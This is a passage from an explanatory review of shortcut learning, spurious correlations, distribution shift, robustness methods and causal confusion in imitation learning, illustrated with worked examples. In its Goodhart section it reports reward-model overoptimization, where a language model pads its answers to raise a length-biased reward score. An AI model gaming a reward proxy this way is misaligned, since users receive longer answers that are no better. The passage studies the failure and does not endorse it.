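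Simplicity bias can do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can widen the gap in performance between groups even when they are the same size, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how simplicity trades off against accuracy in Bayesian inference, which gives more probability to parameter settings that fit the data better. With n examples, the penalty on a solution is roughly

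nL + c log n,

where L is its average loss and c measures its complexity. The solution with the lower penalty is more probable. Suppose the intended rule has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler rule's, but a complexity 5 higher. The simpler rule is more probable up to about 4,200 examples, and the intended rule is more probable after that. If the two have exactly the same loss, as when no example distinguishes them, more data only increases the simpler rule's advantage. Networks trained by SGD do not carry out Bayesian inference, so the figure of 4,200 is only an illustration. But as in the XOR simulations, the more complex rule gains ground only if some examples distinguish it from the simpler one.

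The bias therefore helps if the intended rule is also the one the network learns most easily. If it isn't, the outcome depends on how often the two rules disagree in the training data and how long training continues. The same applies to a reward model that has to infer why people preferred a response, and to an agent that could have earned its reward by pursuing either of two goals.

Sometimes, as with the two clients who supplied identical photographs, only knowledge of the task can settle which rule is intended. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad point out that a bird classifier should rely on shape rather than background texture, while for traffic signs it may be sensible to put colour ahead of shape. They trained models on collages of four small images, any one of which was enough to predict the label. A model trained in the standard way used only a few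 pixels of the easiest image, a handwritten digit. By training several models together and penalising them for relying on the same features, they found predictive features that the standard model had not used. Choosing among these models still required examples from the new conditions or knowledge of the task.

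## What happens to classifiers when objects stop appearing together

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, the closest tag was "mammal".

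### Animals in front of new cameras

Three photographs are too few to measure how often this happens, so Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from camera traps at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Heat or movement triggers these cameras, so no photographer chooses the shot, and each background hardly changes because the camera stays in one place. The researchers trained Inception-v3, a standard image network at the time, on images from ten of the locations. They then tested it on other images from those ten and on images from nine locations that were not in its training data.

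| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The locations were all in one region, and the overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so unfamiliar animals probably do not explain the gap. Cropping out most of the background halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The cropped images include some of the ground, and lighting, viewing angle and camera type also vary between locations, so the background accounts for only part of the failure.

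### Objects that models report because they usually appear

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can report an object that isn't in the image. This error is called object hallucination. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces research on the problem from early image-captioning systems to POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

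When a model wrongly says that an object is in a picture, the cause may be poor perception or a learned expectation about which objects go together. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) separates these causes by asking about two kinds of absent object, those unrelated to the scene and those that usually accompany something in it, such as a chair when the picture shows only a table. If a model wrongly answered "yes" to 3% of questions about the first kind and 15% of questions about the second, the 12-point difference would suggest that it relied on co-occurrence.

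Researchers can also delete an object from a picture and leave the rest unchanged. *ReactBench* (2026) does this with pairs of objects that often appear together. For each pair, it calculates the share of images of A that also contain B and the share of images of B that also contain A, then uses the larger figure. Suppose 1,000 images contain a table and 20 contain a salt shaker, always on a table. Only 2% of the table images contain a salt shaker, but the pair still qualifies because 100% of the salt shaker images contain a table.

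The benchmark *MissingBench-Verified*, released in July 2026, removes an essential part of an object. Photographs of aeroplanes without engines are scarce, so the two almost always appear together in training data. On this benchmark, current models consistently report the removed part as present.

Unusual surroundings can also make a model miss an object that is there. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 vision-language models on objects in unexpected settings and on scenes that lacked an expected object. Even the models that did best on standard benchmarks missed some objects and reported others that weren't there. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for misleading cues automatically. The cues it found include teething toys for babies' dummies and canals for gondolas.

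The error can arise even after part of the model has correctly detected that an object is absent. *NoLan* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5, an older model that joins an image encoder to a language model. When the whole model reported an absent object, the encoder alone usually identified the object as missing. This suggests that the error comes from the language model's priors. However, the test used randomly chosen absent objects, so it does not measure how much of the problem comes from co-occurrence.

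*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the harder version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often accompany those in the picture. The researchers copied internal values from one run of a model into another to find which components changed the answer. All five models had a similar pathway that drove hallucinations. Suppressing it reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered overall accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

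### Scans that identify the hospital

In medicine, the accompanying object can be a mark unrelated to the patient's body. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a model meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It relied on marks that differed between hospitals, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

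A model can do well on pooled data by recognising only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients, and 400 patients at the first have pneumonia but 20 at the second. The model gives every patient from the first hospital the same high score and every patient from the second the same low score. If we randomly draw one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pooled data, and count ties as half right, the model ranks them correctly 79% of the time, although it does no better than chance when both patients come from the same hospital.

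Delzer and Bender measured a similar effect with microscope images of tissue, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. Slides from one hospital looked pinker, and slides from the other more purple. They chose 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network trained on 800 of these scored 99% on the remaining 200. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it scored 55% overall and only 9% in the worst group. The pairing was much stronger than in most medical data, but the example shows that an ordinary validation score can completely hide the problem.

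### Does accuracy in training conditions predict accuracy elsewhere?

These failures might matter less if the model that scores best in training conditions is usually also the best elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often is. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, using a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100% to make the trends straighter.

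CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Among 1,060 models, a straight line relating accuracy on its original test set to accuracy on a second, similarly collected set accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4% among 162 models. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training moved it along the line.

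The main exception was Camelyon17, the collection Delzer and Bender took their slides from. Models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The line also fit the camera-trap results less closely, accounting for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on other pictures and 54% among those trained from scratch.

In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies had missed cases where models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled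 all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, because the networks differed so much from one another. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets, including one where a model sorted scientific abstracts by subject and was tested on abstracts from a different period.

A simplified version of the farm example shows how both patterns can occur. Suppose a model judges a share r of photographs by the ground and the rest by shape, and its judgements of shape are right with probability a. When the ground matches the animal 95% of the time, its accuracy is

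0.95r + a(1 − r).

If the pairing reverses, 0.95 becomes 0.05. The table compares models that differ only in skill with models that differ only in how much they rely on the ground.

| Model | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy with the pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, a = 0.7 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| r = 0.5, a = 0.9 | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| r = 0, a = 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| r = 0.5, a = 0.8 | 87.5% | 42.5% |

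In the first two rows, the model that is better in training conditions is also better after the reversal, but in the last two it is much worse. The size of the shift also matters. If the ground still matched the animal 85% of the time, a model with a = 0.8 would gain from relying on the ground both in training conditions and after the shift. So Miller and colleagues' lines can be real without showing that models ignore spurious features.

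*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one condition that can reverse the positive relation between accuracy on data like the training set and accuracy on shifted data. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, some training labels were wrong and colour was a spurious feature. Among models trained until they fitted every wrong label, those with higher accuracy on the first kind of data tended to have lower accuracy on the second. The relation was positive when the labels were correct or training stopped earlier.

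Spurious features can also distort estimates of accuracy made without labels from the new conditions. One approach bases these estimates on how often different models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that, when a spurious correlation is present, the relation bends into a crescent and agreement is higher than accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too optimistic.

### Groups that the average hides

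A model that is more accurate than another in one setting can also be more accurate overall in a second setting, yet less accurate for most of the people there. Suppose model A is better than model B at the first hospital. At a second hospital, A is right for 78% of patients in a group that makes up 70% of the total, and for 95% of the other patients. Model B is right for 80% of both groups. Model A has the higher average accuracy, 83.1% against 80%, but is the worse choice for most of the patients.

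Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to look for groups of new examples on which the models that did best in training conditions did worst. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. An optimiser then searched for a subset of a chosen size that showed this pattern. They checked each subset on models they had not used to find it.

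Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the original sources and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest area. Using the same method, the researchers found subsets with a clearly negative correlation that made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of the images from a new camera trap, and only 6% of a collection of sketches.

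An optimiser searching for negative correlations tends to find them, so the size of a subset alone is weak evidence. The result is stronger because random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, which suggests that the selected images were not simply difficult. However, most of the datasets had no records that could explain what the selected examples had in common.

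Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations don't establish this, because the cut-off for counting a subset was −0.3, which indicates only a weak tendency across many models.

The correlation also stayed positive when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models they had not trained on these tasks. It was 0.94 on the selected chest X-rays. They caution against reading this as robustness, because these models may have seen all of the data before, or none of it.

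### Comparing environments

Improving average accuracy does not reliably remove a shortcut, so researchers have changed how networks are trained. Invariant risk minimisation searches for stable relations in the features a network learns, and it requires a record of which environment each example came from. The network has to find a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

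Solving this exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler objective. For each environment e, it adds to the ordinary error R_e a penalty of

λ × (slope of R_e with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

where w multiplies the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If making the output larger or smaller would reduce the error in one environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

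"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports an experiment on coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training scored about 17% in the test environment, and invariant risk minimisation scored about 67%.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed why this success may not extend to harder problems. In their linear model of the data, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of the spurious features can look stable across environments by coincidence.

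Suppose the regression on patients uses two symptom scales, each with its own strength and its own error of variance 0.25. The strengths are 1 and 0.5 in one hospital, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Neither scale is stable, but in both hospitals their sum equals 1.5 times the illness plus error of the same variance. A rule that uses the cause and this sum has a mean squared error of 0.18 in both hospitals, compared with 1 for the cause alone, so the method would choose it. At a third hospital, where both scales are reversed, with strength −1, the rule's mean squared error is 8.2. Training on an additional hospital whose strengths did not add up to 1.5 would have exposed the coincidence.

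For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the objective in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on sufficiently different data. Salaudeen and colleagues also cite several studies on larger benchmarks in which no method of this general type consistently beat ordinary training.

### Using labels for the groups

If the designer already knows the spurious feature, they can use group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the error in the worst-off group instead of the average error. Suppose a rule based on shape misclassifies 10% of the animals in every group, while the rule based on the ground has an average error of 5% but misclassifies every cow on sand. Ordinary training would select the ground rule because its average error is lower. Group DRO would select the shape rule because its worst-group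 error is 10%, compared with 100% for the ground rule.

The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with a high loss. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is the step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, one step with a large step size of 0.5 increases the last group's weight from 25% to 46%.

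Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. It can still fail if the network memorises the few exceptions, because their training loss then falls to almost zero without the network learning a rule that works on new exceptions. Delzer and Bender explain that the method therefore needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, or training that stops early.

Deep feature reweighting requires fewer labels. The designer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This relies on the network having already learned the causal features but given them too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so the method works poorly when exceptions to the correlation are very rare.

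### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with several others under conditions meant to resemble medical practice. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups. The validation sets had two images from each of those groups.

Another method tested, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need group labels. An image generator alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the altered picture keeps the label "not smiling".

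The table shows accuracy in the worst group. The first three tasks are artificial or use photographs of celebrities, and the others use medical images. In the "symmetric" sets, the incidental feature matched the class 98% of the time. In the "asymmetric" slides, the feature was evenly split in one class and nearly constant in the other.

| Task | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactuals |
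|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer slides, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Cancer slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The counterfactual method had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the study's nine tests, but on the asymmetric cancer slides it lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. Retraining the last layer did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images and the balanced set had 372, compared with 32 in the other tests.

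The comparison gave the counterfactual method information that the others lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to be the teacher. Delzer and Bender also retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen, and applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas designers normally use it from the start of training. These choices let every method begin from the same network and data, but probably made last-layer retraining look weaker.

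The researchers then tried to infer the group labels by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. In four of the nine tests, the resulting labels were too poor to use. With only two validation images from each rare group, even choosing the training settings was unreliable.

### Whitening the features

Some methods work without group labels. Whitening is one that takes little compute and can be used with linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a trained network's internal features. It rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

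Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain that this can help because of linear classifiers' tendency towards small weights. If a direction in the data has variance λ_k, giving it an influence of v_k on the answer adds

v_k²/λ_k

to the squared size of the weights. A feature with five times the spread has 25 times the variance, so the same influence costs only 1/25 as much. Whitening makes every direction cost the same.

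The theorem covers a simple artificial dataset with one causal feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. At the noise level used in the simulation, if the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, the formula gives the causal feature about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one after whitening. At a 99% match the ratio falls to about five, and it approaches one as the match becomes perfect. Whitening removes the advantage of a prominent feature, but it can distinguish the two features only if the spurious one fails to match the label in some examples.

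On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against backgrounds that usually match them, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped classify celebrities' hair colour. It gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature, and that a model may sometimes need them. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining improved results on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

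### Training classifiers to disagree

Another approach is to train several classifiers that use different features and choose among them afterwards. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn use labelled training data together with unlabelled data from the new conditions. Every classifier has to fit the labels, but a penalty discourages the classifiers from giving related answers on the unlabelled data. For example, the training set might contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled pictures include a cow on a beach. One classifier could call it a cow and another a camel, and a label for that picture would then show which classifier to keep.

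The method needs unlabelled examples in which the features conflict, and then a few labels or a person's judgement. It can also waste effort on features that nobody cares about, because two classifiers can disagree in many ways.

Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at a time on Camelyon17, using a method similar to the one tested on collages of four images. The method needs no data from the new conditions. Some of the classifiers did better at the new hospital than any from ordinary training but worse at the familiar hospitals, so choosing the classifier with the highest ordinary test score would have discarded them. As with the collages, identifying the better classifiers takes further information.

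### Modelling the whole input

A generative classifier changes what the model has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative one learns what inputs with each label look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y given x) is proportional to p(x given y) × p(y).

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 95% of cows and 5% of camels appear on grass, with the rest on sand. Suppose also that 99% of cows and 1% of camels have a cow-like shape. If shape and ground are independent for each kind of animal, the odds that an animal with a cow-like shape on sand is a cow are 99 × 5/95, or about 5.2 to 1, so the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 84%.

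An ordinary logistic classifier with unlimited data and training would reach the same answer here as a generative model. In practice, gradient starvation can keep the classifier from learning shape, whereas a generative model has to represent the animal no matter how informative the ground is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea with modern image and text generators in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. This method needs no group labels, but the computation for each prediction grows with the number of possible labels.

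| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, harder test | Generative classifier, harder test | Ordinary classifier, training conditions | Generative classifier, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
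| Online comments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The harder test is accuracy in the worst group. For Camelyon17 it is accuracy at a new hospital, and for the satellite images it is accuracy in the worst region in later years. Li and colleagues chose settings using only data from training conditions. They trained every model from scratch, so the comparison does not show how a generative classifier would perform against a network pretrained on a large image collection. The generative classifier's gain on Waterbirds was very large, but on hair colour, last-layer retraining came within half a point of it even though retraining balanced only the classes and had no group labels. On online comments, the generative classifier gained eight points in the worst group but lost almost eleven in training conditions.

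## From predicting to acting

A system that chooses actions can change its surroundings, and it may break the correlation it relies on even if nothing else has changed since training. By contrast, a classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change what the next one contains.

### Reading a barometer and forcing it

Suppose a sailor's barometer reads low on 30% of days, and storms follow 80% of the low readings and 10% of the high ones. In 100 days, 24 storms follow low readings and 7 follow high ones, so the overall storm rate is 31%. The readings are useful for forecasting, because a sailor who sets out only after a high reading meets a storm on 10% of trips instead of 31%.

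Now suppose the sailor holds the needle at "high" every day, hoping for better weather. Storms still come on 31% of days, not 10%. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and moving the needle leaves the pressure as it was. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention,

P(storm given high) = 0.10

P(storm given do(high)) = 0.31.

If the untouched needle always follows the pressure, both figures are averages of the same two storm rates, with different weights:

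observed: 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.10

forced: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

An untouched needle at "high" rules out low pressure, but a needle the sailor has forced there gives no information about the pressure, so the probability of low pressure stays at its ordinary 30%. The sailor also loses the forecast, including the warning that used to come before 24 of every 31 storms.

The correlation is still a good guide to decisions that leave the needle alone, such as whether to set sail, but it fails for decisions meant to work by changing the reading. A longer record would not reveal this failure, because a world in which the needle controlled the weather could have produced the same readings and storms. In that world, forcing the needle high would cut storms to 10%.

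The regression on patients has the same problem. Its best weights were 0.2 for exposure and 0.8 for the symptom reading. Someone who used them to choose a treatment would expect a drug that lowered the reading by 1 to reduce the illness by 0.8. But a drug that only suppresses the symptom would not reduce the illness, whereas removing one unit of exposure would reduce it by 1.

### Causal Goodhart and the Lucas critique

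The sailor's mistake is an example of causal Goodhart, one of several kinds of failure that Goodhart's law covers. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines causal Goodhart as a case where proxy and goal correlate but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. In its account, either the goal causes the proxy, as illness raises a symptom reading, or a third factor causes both, as air pressure does in the sailor's case.

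*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to reward models. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against its score produces longer answers that are no better. Picking the longest of several existing answers may still help, because the longer ones tend to be more informative. But when a language model learns to pad its answers, they become longer without becoming more informative.

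In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models, fitted to past data, implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. A simple equation shows what could go wrong. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

When people expect 2% inflation and the actual rate varies around that by chance, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A model fitted to these data predicts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation. But if a government makes 6% its standing policy, workers and firms come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

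Lucas argued that people's decision rules depend on the policy in force, so a change of policy alters the relations that make up an econometric model. He thought this only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when comparing policies, however well the model had fitted past data.

Unexpected inflation does reduce unemployment in this equation, whereas the needle had no effect on the weather. The model fails because it leaves out expectations, which the policy changes. Knowing that one thing causes another is therefore not enough to predict the effect of an intervention if people will adjust to it. How much they adjust is an empirical question. Some Keynesian economists who looked for such adjustments thought the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes.

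### More information and worse driving

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system learns to predict the expert's action from the current situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that a system can get worse at the task even as its predictions improve.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates the problem with two networks that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the one with the unmasked dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on.

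Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten separate spells of braking, each 20 frames long, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each spell and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. On the road, the light depends on the network's own braking, so if the light is off at the start, a car following this rule never brakes.

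De Haan and colleagues found signs of this in results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in a realistic video game, some with a record of the car's past positions and some without.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Times the car needed rescuing | 2.94 | 1.30 |
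| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied widely between runs, and Wang and colleagues had not attributed the gap to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues tested that explanation more directly by adding the previous action to the inputs for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks that received it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the networks without it or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower.

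The remedy first trains one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its input features hidden, so that it can act on any subset. Interventions then determine which features to keep. The system can either try different subsets in the environment and compare total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Pong had 30 features and therefore more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates a separate contribution for each feature instead of testing every combination.

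Trying out subsets removed most of the gap on the two control tasks within tens of episodes. On two of the three games, it removed the whole gap with a network that used the same compressed images without the misleading number. Asking the expert helped on the control tasks but not on the games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this was because agreement with the expert was an imperfect proxy for the score. They did not test the remedy on driving, where trying out a bad policy could be dangerous. The remedy also needs a reward that measures what the designer wants.

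Later methods avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue, so training needs no access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary the state in which each episode begins. Their method needs no reward and no further help from the expert, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an observation that influences the expert. They demonstrated it on two simple control systems.

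### Does more data cure causal confusion?

Language models get most of their training by predicting text in a very large, fixed collection, which amounts to behavioural cloning of the people who wrote it. Some AI safety researchers have argued that such a system may therefore remain causally confused even with a larger model and more data.

Their argument starts with factors that the dataset does not record. A model can reduce its prediction error by relying on whatever correlates with those factors, and diverse data may not prevent this. Suppose storms follow 80% of low barometer readings at one port but only 20% at another, where high ground keeps readings low in most weather. A model trained on equal numbers of low readings from both, with nothing to indicate the port, would predict a 50% chance of a storm after any low reading, which is wrong at both ports. Adding data from the port where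 people will use the model helps only if the model can distinguish the ports or if that port dominates the data.

The error matters most when someone uses the model to make decisions, because the model's actions can create situations that were rare in training. A problem like the one in the brake light example can occur when a model writes text. A precise claim early in a document is usually evidence that the author knows the subject. If the model made up the claim, it isn't evidence of knowledge, but a model that learned only to predict documents may continue as though a knowledgeable author had written it.

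Developers can train the model further on data from its own actions. But a sudden change could do damage before they have collected enough data, and ordinary training on it may only replace one unreliable correlation with another. The least certain step in the argument is whether fine-tuning corrects what the model learned earlier. Retraining the last layer of a classifier sometimes corrected it, but only with examples where the misleading feature predicted the wrong label.

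The argument is weaker for language than for barometer readings, since the surrounding text often contains clues to the missing factors. A network may also learn more about the process behind its data than the prediction task seems to require. Richens and Everitt, two researchers at Google DeepMind, cite an experiment with a network trained only to predict legal moves in the game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution.

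### Learning how to experiment

Text also contains many records of interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Accounts of debugging similarly describe what a programmer changed and what happened next. A reader can learn both particular causal facts and a general method for finding new ones from these accounts.

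Lampinen and colleagues tested the second possibility with a small system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to maximise a chosen variable. An agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In those recordings, D never influenced E, although the two could correlate. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations.

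In another version, the system had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to experiment on the relevant variables and ignore the rest, including for combinations that never appeared in the recordings.

This agent and the brake-light network both learned by imitation. The driving recordings contained no experiments for the network to copy, such as someone switching on the brake light without braking. Lampinen and colleagues trained their agent on an expert's demonstrations of how to find out what causes what, and the agent could intervene for itself afterwards. They confirmed that observing the variables during the test, without intervening, was not enough.

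Explanations can supply information that the examples lack. In a separate task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict written explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, while those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

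The language model in the study was Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained only to predict text. It received four worked examples of experiments to find which of three properties earned a reward. In the examples the answer was always one of two properties, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could find the third property only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had chosen examples that worked well on the first two properties, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt. They expect active training to give more robust strategies, and many language models now receive some.

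An agent that can act can also test a belief directly. Suppose the sailor holds the needle at "high" for 20 days and six storms come. If forcing the needle does nothing, the chance of a storm each day is 31%, and if it works, the chance is 10%. Assuming days are independent, six storms are more than 20 times as likely in the first case as in the second. This test does little harm because the storms would have come anyway, but testing a belief about a drug or a power grid can do harm. An agent also has to doubt a correlation before it has a reason to test it.

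### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In their set-up, the agent makes a decision in an environment of variables that influence one another, and a utility function measures how good the outcome is. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

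If an agent has zero regret under every shift in the class considered, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If the regret is small, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model, which may miss some weak links and has errors in its probabilities that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

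The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must choose whether to sail without looking at the barometer. Sailing is worth 1 in calm weather and −1 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0, so the agent should sail if the chance of a storm is below 50%. An observer wants to learn p, the agent's estimate of the chance of a storm when someone forces the needle high. The agent knows that with probability q something will bring on a storm, and that otherwise someone will force the needle high. It should therefore put the chance of a storm at

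q + (1 − q)p.

The observer raises q until the agent stops sailing. An agent with p = 0.31 stops at q = 0.28. An agent that mistakes a forced reading for a natural one has p = 0.10 and sails until q reaches 0.44. At q = 0.40, this second agent loses an average of 0.17 per trip, so it cannot have low regret without learning what forcing the needle does.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, but the decision must not alter the variables that affect the utility. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do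 change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory.

The shifts include interventions on every variable, so some of them would break even a correlation as stable as the one between the tides and the brightness of the night. The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to work under ordinary conditions.

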